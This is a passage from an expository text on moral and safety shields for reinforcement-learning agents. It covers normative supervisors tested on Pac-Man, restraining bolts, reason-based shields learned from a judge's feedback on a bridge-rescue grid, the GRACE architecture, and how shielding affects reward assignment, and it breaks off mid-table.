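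They tested the method on ten control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 in all ten. In seven, it also earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods that reached 1.000. In some tasks, though, the added safety came with considerably lower reward. When the cart had to move at a target speed while balancing the pole, the shielded agent scored 31, while an algorithm that limits only the average cost scored 171 with a safety probability of 0.81.

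The shielded agent violated constraints early in training because the Gaussian process was not yet well calibrated. A robot learning among real people would most need protection during this period. A designer could reduce the problem by first collecting data under the backup policy, but this would provide little information about states that only the learned policy visits.

In the most complex task, a simulated hopping robot with eleven state variables, the shield intervened at every step. The backup policy kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps and collected the full reward for doing so, but the learned policy never acted because the region that Goodall and Belardinelli could verify was too small. A robot that can stop immediately avoids this problem under the rule against pushing, because "idle" is a backup policy that works in every state.

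## Moral shields built from written norms

The bridge-guarding network learned its rule from labelled examples, so changing the rule means relabelling the examples and retraining the network. A designer can instead write the rule down and have a program compute which actions the rule forbids in the current state. The result is a moral shield, a shield whose set of permitted actions follows from moral obligations.

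Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built one in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). Their normative supervisor keeps its norms in a list, the norm base, which is separate from the agent's policy. At every step, it works as follows:

1. A translator turns the current state into facts, such as "the robot is directly above the bridge".
2. The translator adds rules that connect the norms to the actions available in this state.
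3. A theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, works out which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions and passes the rest to the policy. If one action is obligatory, it passes on only that one.

### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

Neufeld and colleagues write their norms in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, and "defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. Moral rules need this because most of them have exceptions. In classical logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you add more.

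| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Obligation | The robot must stay off the bridge while someone is on it. |
| Permission | The robot may wait on the shore. |
| Exception | The robot may enter an occupied bridge if someone is drowning. |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | If the robot has pushed someone into the water, it must pull them out. |

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after the agent has broken another obligation, or while it is breaking one.

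The logic needs only one basic symbol, O, for "it is obligatory that". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, O(¬p). An action is weakly permitted if no prohibition against it holds. It is strongly permitted if a rule explicitly permits it, as an exception does.

The norm base also contains constitutive norms, which have the form "x counts as y". The robot has a "down" action but no "enter the bridge" action, so the designer has to add that moving down counts as entering the bridge when the robot is directly above the bridge.

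### One inference by hand

Three rules are enough to show how an exception works:

r₀: occupied ⇒ O(¬enter)  
r₁: drowning ⇝ enter  
r₂: above_bridge, O(¬enter) ⇒ O(¬down)

The double arrow marks an ordinary defeasible rule. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which can't establish an obligation and only blocks one.

Suppose the robot is directly above the bridge, someone is standing at the far end, and nobody is in the water. The facts are "above_bridge" and "occupied". The prover looks for an argument for each possible obligation, then for counterarguments, then for stronger arguments against those:

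- Rule r₀ supports O(¬enter), because "occupied" is a fact.
- Rule r₁ would block this, but "drowning" is not a fact, so the prover discards r₁ and O(¬enter) holds.
- Both conditions of r₂ are now true and no rule opposes it, so O(¬down) holds.

The supervisor removes "down" and passes the other five actions to the policy.

Then someone falls into the water, and the translator adds the fact "drowning". Rule r₀ still applies, but so does r₁, and no stronger rule overrides r₁. The prover can no longer establish O(¬enter), so one of r₂'s conditions no longer holds and "down" is permitted again. The exception covers only entering the bridge. A separate norm against pushing would still forbid "down" if someone stood on the first tile.

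The robot may now enter the bridge but doesn't have to. To require entry, the designer replaces r₁ with "drowning ⇒ O(enter)", gives the new rule priority over r₀, and adds that an obligation to enter implies an obligation to move down. "Down" is then the only compliant action. If the designer omits the priority, the two rules block each other, so the prover establishes neither obligation and the robot is free to ignore the drowning person.

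### Vegan Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man. The agent earns 10 points per food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches it. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm base forbids eating ghosts.

The translator passes on the positions of Pac-Man and the two ghosts and whether each ghost is scared. It omits walls and food, which no norm mentions. Constitutive norms then link the prohibition to the five actions (the four moves and stopping). Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one step of the cell to the north. Pac-Man can't know where the ghost will move next, so any action that might end in eating it, including stopping, counts as a violation.

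The translator creates these linking rules only for the current positions, which keeps the problem small. In the tests reported in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), the prover rarely had to process more than 50 rules. It took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 milliseconds.

### Where the filter sits

Dargasz calls the supervisor a post-shield. The label fits Neufeld and colleagues' statement, in the introduction of the 2021 paper, that the supervisor "corrects the choice of a given action from the policy" when the action violates a norm.

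Their architecture is a pre-shield. A localization module determines the state and the possible actions and sends both to the supervisor, which filters the actions. The policy then chooses the compliant action with the highest Q-value, so it never proposes an action for the supervisor to check. Neufeld's (2023) dissertation on the same project, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, likewise describes the method as removing non-compliant actions from the agent's options in each state.

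The trained Pac-Man agent is greedy, so it would behave the same behind a post-shield with a complete preference list. The list would save little computing time, because the prover evaluates all the actions in one run.

### When no action complies

A shield computed from a game keeps the agent in states where a permitted action always remains. The normative supervisor checks only the next step, so it can let the agent enter a state where every action breaks a norm. In Pac-Man, this happens when the agent is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, because it might eat a ghost whether it moves or stops.

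The supervisor then searches for the least bad action. For each action a, it adds O(a) to the facts, as if the action were obligatory, and runs the prover again. Rules that forbid a now count as defeated. The score is

score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor passes the highest-scoring action to the policy. If several actions tie, it passes them all, and the policy picks the one with the highest Q-value. The search took 45.6 milliseconds on average in the 2022 tests. Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

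The score counts rules regardless of how serious they are. Suppose the robot is on the bridge with one person in front of it and another behind, and only "down", "up" and "idle" are available. One norm forbids pushing people and another forbids blocking the bridge by standing still. Five rules are in force: the two norms, two rules that link pushing to "down" and "up", and one that links blocking to "idle". Each action defeats one rule and leaves four, so all three score 4 − 1 = 3. The supervisor lets the robot choose among all three, and the robot pushes someone if "down" has the highest Q-value. The designer can prevent this by adding an exception that permits standing still between two people, but only after thinking of the situation. The score also depends on how the rules are written. If the designer included two copies of the rule that links "down" to pushing, going down would defeat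 two rules instead of one.

Contrary-to-duty obligations give the designer some control over this choice. The philosopher James Forrester's example is that Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. The Pac-Man version adds the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still. Neufeld and colleagues applied this norm to a recorded state in which one scared ghost was directly to the east and the other was around a corner to the northwest. Moving east or west broke both the new norm and the old one, so the supervisor recommended only stopping, although the state still counted as a violation.

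### What happened in the games

The 2021 paper reports six tests of 100 games each. The "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts, while the "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ones. The "vegetarian" norm base forbids eating the blue ghost but not the orange one.

| Norm base | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
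| None | Hungry | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Vegan | Safe | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegetarian | Hungry | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian with danger zones | Hungry | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

The clearest result came from the hungry policy, which ate 170 ghosts in 100 games without norms and none with the vegan norm. It lost the points for eating ghosts but won about as many games as before.

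Whenever the supervisor finds no compliant action, it saves a report of the state. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to identify four "danger zones" in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and then added a norm against entering them when a ghost is near. The number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one to zero, which is too small a change to show that the new norm worked.

For the 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent for longer and ran 1,000 games per test. These are the results for the hungry policy:

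| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian with danger zones | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
| Vegan, cautious | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, all-or-nothing | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
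| Vegan, switch | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 / 0.043 |

The perfect record under the vegan norm did not last, and the agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a vegan Pac-Man has no compliant action only when it is caught between two scared ghosts or is in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. Almost all the recorded violations happened when it was caught between two ghosts. The prover applied the norm correctly each time, but by then no compliant action was left.

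Pac-Man can also eat a forbidden ghost without the supervisor detecting a violation. If Pac-Man and the blue ghost move onto a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it. The supervisor checks the move before the ghost becomes scared, when the norm does not yet apply.

The cautious norm base puts the power pellets off-limits, so the ghosts never become scared. Pac-Man doesn't need these pellets to win, yet it won only 13.9% of its games. The norm created new places where ghosts could trap it. The policy also kept selecting moves through the forbidden cells, and when its second choice was to stop, Pac-Man stayed where it was. The over-cautious version forbids whole regions of the maze that contain food, which makes winning impossible. The supervisor enforced this norm as reliably as the others.

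The last two norm bases contain exceptions that depend on the past. Under "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man may eat any ghost once it has eaten one. Under "switch", it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour. The supervisor records the first violation as a lasting fact. Under "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts, 55 of them in violation of its norms. Under "switch", it ate 68 and broke its norms 57 times. Neufeld and colleagues consider these violation rates significantly higher than under the plain vegan norm, and suggest that the rewards for permitted ghosts drew the agent towards situations where it could not avoid eating one. This explanation is plausible, but with about 50 events in 1,000 games, a difference of 12 or 14 could easily be due to chance.

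### Training for compliance with restraining bolts

The supervisor's main weakness in these games was that it couldn't plan. An agent that learns about the norms during training can avoid the corridor before the ghosts close in. In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan proposed a method for training such agents in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. The term "restraining bolt" comes from *Star Wars*, where it is a device that keeps droids obedient.

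The original restraining bolt, by De Giacomo and colleagues, rewards an agent for satisfying formulas in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. This works badly for conditional norms. The norm "if you are at a tree, don't cut wood" is satisfied whenever the agent is not at a tree, so the agent is rewarded just for being elsewhere. Neufeld and colleagues give an example with a merchant who gathers resources and carries them to a market. With a discount factor of 0.9, no reward for compliance works, because it would have to exceed 103 to stop the merchant from cutting wood and stay below 60 to stop the merchant from lingering on the way to collect more reward. An article on Robohub about this line of work calls the lingering "procrastination".

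Their normative restraining bolt instead penalises violations. A small automaton tracks each norm, and the agent loses points when the automaton registers a violation. Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms:

- The merchant must avoid dangerous areas (penalty 5), but if bandits attack there, it must give up its goods (penalty 120). It had to cross the first dangerous area, where it gave up its goods as the contrary-to-duty obligation requires. It avoided the second.
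- The merchant must not cut wood (penalty 100), except when it carries none. In that case, a reward of 100 cancels the penalty. It cut wood once.
- The merchant must reach the market before sunset (penalty 50). It took a shorter and less profitable route.

In the third case, the merchant has to choose the shorter route long before sunset, when no single step yet breaks the norm. Training can teach it to do so, whereas a supervisor that checks one step at a time would let it take the longer route.

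| | Normative supervisor | Normative restraining bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | A defeater or a stronger rule | A reward that cancels the penalty |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations | An extra rule that affects the least-bad score | A separate penalty |
| Deadlines | Not covered | Covered |
| Priority between norms | Explicit ranking of rules | Size of the penalties |
| Changing a norm | Edit the norm base | Retrain the agent |
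| An action that breaks a norm | Removed if another action complies | Available at a price |

The last row shows why a restraining bolt is not a shield. The merchant breaks norms while it learns, and even after training it would enter a dangerous area for a large enough profit. Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error. They suggest using the methods of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to compute the smallest penalties that would work, but these would depend on the environment, as they did in the bridge example.

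In the dissertation, Neufeld concludes that filtering and norm-guided training are both flawed and "best utilized in tandem". Training would teach the robot to plan around an occupied bridge, and the supervisor would stop it if it tried to push someone anyway.

### Who writes the norms

Both methods need a person to write the norms. Dargasz objects that this requires a complete and correct set of rules at the design stage, although philosophers don't agree on what those rules are. Even a short list of rules can fail, as in Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, which opens Neufeld's dissertation. Three ranked laws govern the robot in the story, but a weakly worded order and an unusually strong instruction to protect itself balance each other, so the robot circles its destination endlessly.

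One reply is that the list doesn't have to be complete from the start, because the designer can revise it without retraining the agent. The violation reports help with these revisions, and the danger zones came from them. But a report can lead to a new norm only after something has gone wrong, and only if the supervisor detects it. The supervisor would have recorded nothing when Pac-Man ate the ghost on the power pellet. The logic also lets a person trace the prover's verdict back to the rule responsible. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) extends this with a supervisor meant to explain the agent's behaviour as well as guide it.

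Another reply is that a program can learn the rules. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines an agent's own exploration with imitation of experts to learn norms as defeasible constraints that people can read. Dargasz's agent learns its obligations from feedback. With either method, somebody still has to choose the experts or judges. A learned risk estimator also depends on human judgement. Dargasz's decision to label pushes as violations, but not entering an occupied bridge, was also a norm, though a less visible one than a rule written in a norm base.

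Dargasz also objects that the supervisor enforces only moral constraints and can't pursue moral goals such as a rescue. This is largely true of the Pac-Man norms, which are nearly all prohibitions, but the logic can also express a duty to act. For example, a rule could make "pull out" obligatory whenever the robot is next to someone in the water. Getting the robot to that person is harder, because the designer would have to write the route into the rules, one obligatory move at a time.

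The first objection still applies to Dargasz's own agent, because the agent learns from a simulated moral judge that follows rules fixed in advance.

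## Moral shields built from learned reasons

Baum and colleagues designed a moral shield for an agent that starts without any moral rules. When the agent does something wrong, a moral judge reports what it should have done and why, and the agent adds this to its rules. The judge can be a person, a committee or, for testing, a program. Baum and colleagues published the design without experiments, and Dargasz later built it and tested it on the simulated bridge.

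The design relies on normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. For example, the fact that someone is drowning is a reason to rescue them. People act on such reasons without settling which ethical theory is correct. Dargasz argues that the alternatives assume a type of theory, because using a moral reward means judging actions by their consequences and using a norm base means judging them by rules.

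Baum and colleagues therefore require only that an agent's actions be justified, meaning that its own reasons support them on balance. A robot that hasn't yet learned to help drowning people can walk past someone drowning and still be justified in this sense. They call an action justifiable if the reasons that actually exist support it. The judge's feedback should bring the agent's reasons closer to these actual reasons.

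### From facts to permitted actions

In each state, the agent receives a list of morally relevant facts. Its moral knowledge, called a reason theory, consists of default rules, which link facts to obligations, and a priority order among these rules. For the bridge, the robot needs two rules:

δ₁: occupied → no_push  
δ₂: drowning → rescue

If someone is on the bridge, the robot must not push them off, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. These default rules are defeasible, like the rules in a norm base. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty.

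For each obligation φ, let A(φ, s) be the set of actions with which the agent can start fulfilling it in state s. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It looks up which facts are true and which rules they trigger.
2. It checks whether any single action would satisfy all the resulting obligations. If none would, it records that they conflict.
3. It looks for a set of rules that it can consistently act on, called a proper scenario. If there are several, it picks one at random.
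4. It permits only the actions that satisfy every obligation in this set:

shield(s) = ⋂ A(φ, s), taken over all obligations φ in the chosen set

Suppose the robot is on the bridge, with one person in front of it and another in the water beside it. The first rule permits everything except "down", and the second permits only "pull out". Both rules permit "pull out", so the robot can satisfy both obligations.

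A set of rules is a proper scenario if it contains exactly the rules that are binding once the agent accepts that set. A binding rule meets these conditions:

- It is triggered, which means that its fact is true.
- It is not conflicted, which means that the accepted obligations don't exclude its own obligation.
- It is not defeated, which means that no triggered rule with higher priority excludes its obligation.

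The shield always permits at least one action, because obligations that no single action can satisfy together never appear in the same proper scenario. But if no action satisfies a particular obligation on its own, the agent drops that obligation. On the second tile of the icy bridge described earlier, every action exceeded the risk threshold of 0.05. If the designer used this threshold to define A(no_push, s), the set would be empty there. Under the definition by Baum and colleagues, δ₁ would then no longer be binding, and the shield would permit even "down", which is certain to push the person. A designer can prevent this by always counting the safest available action as satisfying the constraint.

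### The dilemma before and after feedback

The robot now stands on the northern shore, directly above a person on the bridge, while someone else is drowning on the far side. The robot can only start the rescue by moving "down", which is the one action that δ₁ forbids. No action satisfies both obligations, so the agent records a conflict.

It then tests every possible set of rules. At first it has no priority between them:

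| Rules the agent accepts | Binding rules before feedback | Binding rules after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | None |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None | None |

A set of accepted rules is a proper scenario if it contains exactly the binding rules. Before feedback, δ₁ alone and δ₂ alone each form a proper scenario. The agent picks one at random so that it doesn't get stuck between them.

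Suppose the agent picks δ₁. The shield blocks "down", and the robot stays on the shore. A judge who puts rescue first then returns the pair (rescue, drowning), meaning the robot should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent already has this rule, so it only adds the priority δ₂ > δ₁.

When the same situation occurs again, δ₂ defeats δ₁, so accepting δ₂ is the only option. The robot moves down, even though this pushes the person on the bridge into the water.

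The published update procedure can also record a priority that the judge never intended. Suppose the robot knows only δ₁. It is on the bridge with one person in front of it and another in the water beside it, and it idles. The judge returns (rescue, drowning). The agent adds δ₂ and ranks it above δ₁, because the procedure ranks a corrected rule above every rule the agent has just acted on. But the two obligations don't conflict here, since "pull out" would satisfy both. In a real dilemma, the robot would now push someone because of this unintended priority.

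A judge who puts not pushing first would then correct the agent, which would add δ₁ > δ₂. The procedure never deletes a priority, so each rule would rank above the other even though the judge had been consistent. Recording priorities only between conflicting rules would avoid this. Baum and colleagues leave handling inconsistent feedback to future work.

### Why a rescue gets its own policy

Baum and colleagues assumed that the agent knows from the start which actions satisfy each obligation. Dargasz had to supply this knowledge. For the rule against pushing, it comes from the bridge-guarding network, and for the rescue, Dargasz trained a separate network. The rescue network's policy selects one action in each state, so A(rescue, s) contains only that action.

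A shield could enforce the rescue by blocking the other five actions, but the delivery policy would then have no choice to make. Dargasz's design therefore gives control to the rescue policy whenever the accepted rules include a moral goal. If they include only constraints, the delivery policy keeps control and sends its preference list to the post-shield. Once nobody is in the water, the robot resumes its delivery.

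The rescue policy's actions bypass the shield, but Dargasz proves that they still satisfy every other obligation the agent has accepted. If the rescue action violated the rule against pushing, no action would satisfy both obligations, because only that action serves the rescue. The agent would then have recorded a conflict and could not have accepted both. The robot therefore pushes someone during a rescue only after it has set δ₁ aside.

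Allowing only one rescue action can create unnecessary conflicts. If two bridges lead to the drowning person equally fast and the rescue policy selects the occupied one, the agent records a conflict and pushes someone. This would not happen if the rescue policy gave the shield a preference list containing all equally fast actions and the shield chose among them.

### A thousand episodes at the bridge

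The judge in Dargasz's experiments was a program with a fixed reason theory that ranked rescuing people above not pushing them into the water. Dargasz considers this ranking reasonable for a judge who doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in. The delivery and rescue networks each trained for 3,000 episodes, and the agent then received feedback for 100 more. It learned both rules and which one took priority. The agent could not observe how much time a drowning person had left.

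Dargasz compared it with the agent trained on a weighted reward. For a robot that always starts in the same place, a moral weight of 0.53 would have been enough. Covering all possible states raised the computed weight to 3.56, although Dargasz reports using 3.45 in training. The most demanding state is one in which the robot is about to deliver its package and has to turn back for a rescue. Each agent then completed 1,000 test episodes:

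| | Reason-based agent | Weighted-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent detected 44 conflicts between its obligations and made 44 pushes. Whenever it could satisfy both obligations, it did. In a conflict, it pushed the person on the bridge and later pulled them out.

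The weighted-reward agent waited for the bridge to clear. Both agents trained with a discount factor of 0.9, so delaying a rescue worth 1 by one step reduces its value by at most 0.1, while a push carries a penalty of 1. In this environment, a robot that sets off one step later also still reaches the drowning person in time.

Both agents made a rescue in every episode in which someone was in the water, so the difference in rescues doesn't mean that the reason-based agent was less reliable. The weighted-reward agent learned where the second person always falls in, went there before delivering its package and waited for the fall. The reason-based agent has no obligation to rescue anyone until somebody is in the water, so it carried on with its delivery. Its arrival often ended the episode before the second person fell in.

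Dargasz regards both habits of the weighted-reward agent as overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training environment that don't hold elsewhere. This is convincing for the habit of anticipating accidents, because a robot that stands at one spot on the shore delivers nothing while it is there and is useless if people fall in somewhere else. It is less convincing for the habit of waiting for someone to step aside, since the robot doesn't need to know exactly how long a person can stay afloat, only that a one-step delay rarely makes the difference.

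The 44 pushes also result from the judge teaching the robot to put rescue first. The same architecture could have learned to put not pushing first. The robot would then have waited for the bridge to clear, and it would probably still have made most of the rescues. Dargasz used the rescue-first judge in all the experiments. Neither strict ranking accounts for how much harm a short wait would do, which is the deciding consideration in this case.

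### When drowning and pushing depend on chance

To test whether the priority carries over to less predictable conditions, Dargasz placed the trained agent in an environment where a collision pushes someone in with probability 0.5 and a person in the water may drown at any step. All 1,000 episodes started in the dilemma, and the agent kept its networks and its rules. It always chose the rescue and always delivered the package:

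| Chance of drowning per step | Pushes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 456 | 761 |
| 0.11 | 458 | 719 |
| 0.30 | 450 | 413 |

Dargasz presents this consistency as moral robustness, which requires changes in behaviour to be proportional to morally significant changes in circumstances. A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 is hardly significant, but it could make an agent that weighs expected rewards switch from waiting to pushing. The reason-based agent can't switch in this way. However, it also acts the same at 0.30, where most rescues fail, so it satisfies only half of the definition.

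A rough calculation compares the priority with waiting. At a drowning risk of 0.10, waiting one more step multiplies the person's chance of survival by 0.9. If the bridge cleared within that step, a robot that waited would make about 76 fewer rescues and 456 fewer pushes per 1,000 episodes. At a risk of 0.30, it would make about 124 fewer rescues and 450 fewer pushes. Many people would choose to wait in both cases, especially since those who are pushed may drown too.

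Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, a benchmark of 98 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, show how little a strict ranking cares about amounts. In one dilemma, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can divert it, which kills three, or push one bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. One norm forbids harming someone personally, and the other demands as little harm as possible. The benchmark scores a policy from 0 to 1 on each norm and then takes a weighted average, in which the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. This gives the following totals:

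| Action | Personal harm ranked first | Total harm ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the ranking of the norms turns the worst action into the best. With personal harm ranked first, reducing the probability of a push by one percentage point adds 200 × 0.01 = 2 to the weighted sum, while saving all five people adds at most 1. Rosen and colleagues chose the weights so that no gain on a lower norm can make up for a noticeable loss on a higher one.

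Dargasz concedes that probabilities should sometimes matter and compares the problem to the charge that strict duty ethics is fanatical because it would uphold a rule even if the result were a catastrophe. In real life, a judge could use cues such as how frantically a swimmer is moving to estimate whether the robot can wait. But Dargasz doesn't want the judge to learn the drowning probabilities of an artificial test environment, since the agent would then acquire a priority that fits only the simulator.

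One version of Horty's framework might solve this problem. In that version, reasons themselves determine the priorities, so the order can change with the circumstances. A judge could then teach the robot to give rescue priority over not pushing when the swimmer is struggling, and the reverse when the swimmer is calm. Baum et al. and Dargasz use the simpler version, in which the order is fixed.

Moral obligations also take strict priority over the delivery. In another test, the person in the water could not get out but was in no danger of drowning. The robot could go straight to them or take a slightly longer route past the delivery point. It took the direct route, although Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been acceptable. The weighted-reward agent did the same. Even when placed next to the delivery point, that agent walked around it, probably because making the delivery would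 have ended the episode before a rescue. Dargasz suggests adding practical reasons to the reason theory, so that a judge could teach the agent when a delivery may come first.

### When people fall in somewhere else

The stochastic tests left the layout of the environment unchanged. In a further experiment, Dargasz trained both agents in a version with two bridges, where a person fell in from the southern shore, and then moved the danger spot to the upper part of the right-hand bridge.

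| Rescues / episodes with someone in the water | Reason-based agent | Weighted-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original spot | 536 / 537 | 877 / 877 |
| New spot, before retraining | 99 / 396 | 61 / 791 |
| New spot, after retraining | 417 / 396 | 817 / 817 |

The 396 in the last row matches the one in the row above and is smaller than the number of rescues, so it may be a copying error.

Both agents failed when the spot moved. The reason-based agent still applied the priority it had learned from the judge and correctly concluded that it had to rescue someone, but its rescue network steered it towards the old spot. The network had overfitted to that location, as had the weighted-reward agent. Dargasz notes that training on more varied environments could have prevented this.

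The reason-based agent was easier to repair. Dargasz trained a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The weighted-reward agent needed its moral weight raised from 1.95 to 2.2 and its entire policy trained for another 30,000 episodes. But replacing one network isn't always enough, because the delivery policy has to fit the shield.

The reason-based design also handled the nine-by-nine grid on which the weight calculation ran out of time. The agent made 1,000 deliveries, and it made 568 rescues in the 577 episodes with someone in the water. It pushed people 40 times, again exactly as often as it detected a conflict.

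### What the judge means and what the network learns

The agent learns its obligations from the judge, but its networks learn how to fulfil them from rewards that the designer wrote separately. A network's choices can therefore conflict with the judge's, as the bridge-guarding network's did over whether to enter an occupied bridge.

The rescue has the same problem. If several people are in the water, the judge expects the robot to take the shortest path to whoever fell in first. The network receives its reward when the water is empty, so it learned to start with the nearest person. So if the robot pushes someone off the bridge on its way to a rescue, it pulls that person out first. This differs from what the judge taught, though Dargasz finds it reasonable in the circumstances.

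Feedback can't correct such behaviour in the current design. When the judge reports a violation, the agent ignores the report because it already has the right rule and the right priority. Dargasz offers the agent's displayed reasoning as grounds for trusting the agent, but that reasoning would still look correct, so an observer could notice the violation only by watching what the robot does.

Dargasz proposes more specific rules, for instance about whom to rescue first, and rewards that reflect what human judges mean by an obligation. The same approach could give the robot one rule for rescuing people and another for rescuing animals, and a judge could teach it to put people first.

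### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the design to almost any kind of agent, including those built on language models. GRACE divides each decision among three modules:

1. The moral module applies a reason theory to the situation and derives the permissible types of action.
2. The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a concrete action that serves its task and belongs to one of these types.
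3. The guard checks this action. If it belongs to none of the permissible types, the guard blocks it and can request or suggest another.

GRACE thus restricts the agent before it chooses and checks its choice afterwards. The restriction is looser than an ordinary pre-shield's because the moral module gives the agent descriptions such as "report the risk", and the agent has to work out which concrete actions fit them. The guard is meant to catch any mistakes the agent makes in doing so.

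Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that has rules to protect private data and to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classifies their location as private, so the therapist does nothing. A moral advisor, who has the same role as the judge, objects that the therapist should have reported the danger because it was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a rule to report foreseeable danger and ranks it above the privacy rule.

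If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes, and neither has priority. The agent designed by Baum and colleagues would choose at random. In GRACE, the decision-making module chooses, and it can consider how serious the danger is and whether an intervention would help. If the module decides to report the danger by phone, the guard can reject a call to any number that doesn't belong to an emergency service.

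This gives probabilities a role they lack in Dargasz's agent, though only where the reason theory leaves a conflict open. It also means the module responsible for the task settles a moral question. An assistant that mainly aims to keep its patients satisfied might give too much weight to the request not to intervene.

GRACE handles the advisor's feedback more carefully than Dargasz's agent does. Its moral module checks whether it wrongly permitted the action. If it didn't, the agent must have violated the restriction and the guard must have missed the violation, so the moral module forwards the feedback to them. For the robot that rescues people in the wrong order, the correction would reach the component that caused the problem. Jahn and colleagues don't specify how that component would learn from it.

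They report no measurements and use the therapy cases as illustrations. They cite two prototypes, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent down or impairs its work, how reliably the agent follows its constraints, and how well it learns from human overseers.

### Whose judgement the agent learns

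An agent that learns its reasons from a judge also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge had seen nothing wrong in leaving people to drown, the robot would never have learned to rescue them. Dargasz accepts that nobody can establish conclusively which reasoning is sound without knowing which ethical theory is true, but replies that the agent only has to be justifiable and trustworthy, not right in an absolute sense. This standard is easier for the agent to meet, but it demands just as much of the judge, because the agent's actions are only as justifiable as the reasons it was given.

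Dargasz suggests involving ethicists in the feedback and starting the agent with a few reasons that many ethical theories support. Dargasz would not let just anyone act as judge, and relying on majority opinion isn't safe either, because the agent's morality might then rest on popularity alone. Research on voting and public deliberation could help decide who should judge. Jahn and colleagues mention expert committees and collectively written constitutions as possible advisors.

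These proposals require somebody to choose the initial reasons, which is some of the work that learning from feedback was supposed to avoid. A judge can still respond to one case at a time, and it is easier to see that the robot should have helped a particular drowning person than to write a complete set of rules for bridges. But the robot has to make the mistake first, and on a real bridge somebody could die as a result. Early feedback would therefore have to come from a simulator, where a human judge would see only the situations that the designer had thought to include.

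## What shielding does to learning

When a post-shield replaces a robot's proposed action during training, the learning algorithm must credit the resulting reward to one of the two actions. This choice affects how fast the robot learns, which policy it ends up with and what it does if someone later removes the shield. A pre-shielded robot doesn't have this problem, because the action it chooses is always the one executed.

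### Three ways to assign the reward

The robot from the earlier example has its delivery point straight below it, five steps away over an occupied bridge. The person on the bridge never moves, and the detour over an empty bridge takes nine steps. After training without a shield, the robot has Q-values of 0.961 for "down", 0.951 for "idle" and 0.941 for "left". It then keeps learning behind a post-shield that takes a single proposal and replaces it with "idle" if it is forbidden. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.99.

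The robot proposes "down", the shield executes "idle", and the robot receives a reward of 0 and stays in the same state. The highest Q-value there is still 0.961, so an ordinary update moves a Q-value halfway towards

0 + 0.99 × 0.961 = 0.951

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* offers two options for the rejected proposal. The agent can punish it or give it the reward that followed the executed action. In both cases, the agent also updates the executed action. The remaining option is to update only the executed action. With a punishment of −1, the Q-values after one step are:

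| Option | down | idle | left |
|---|---|---|---|
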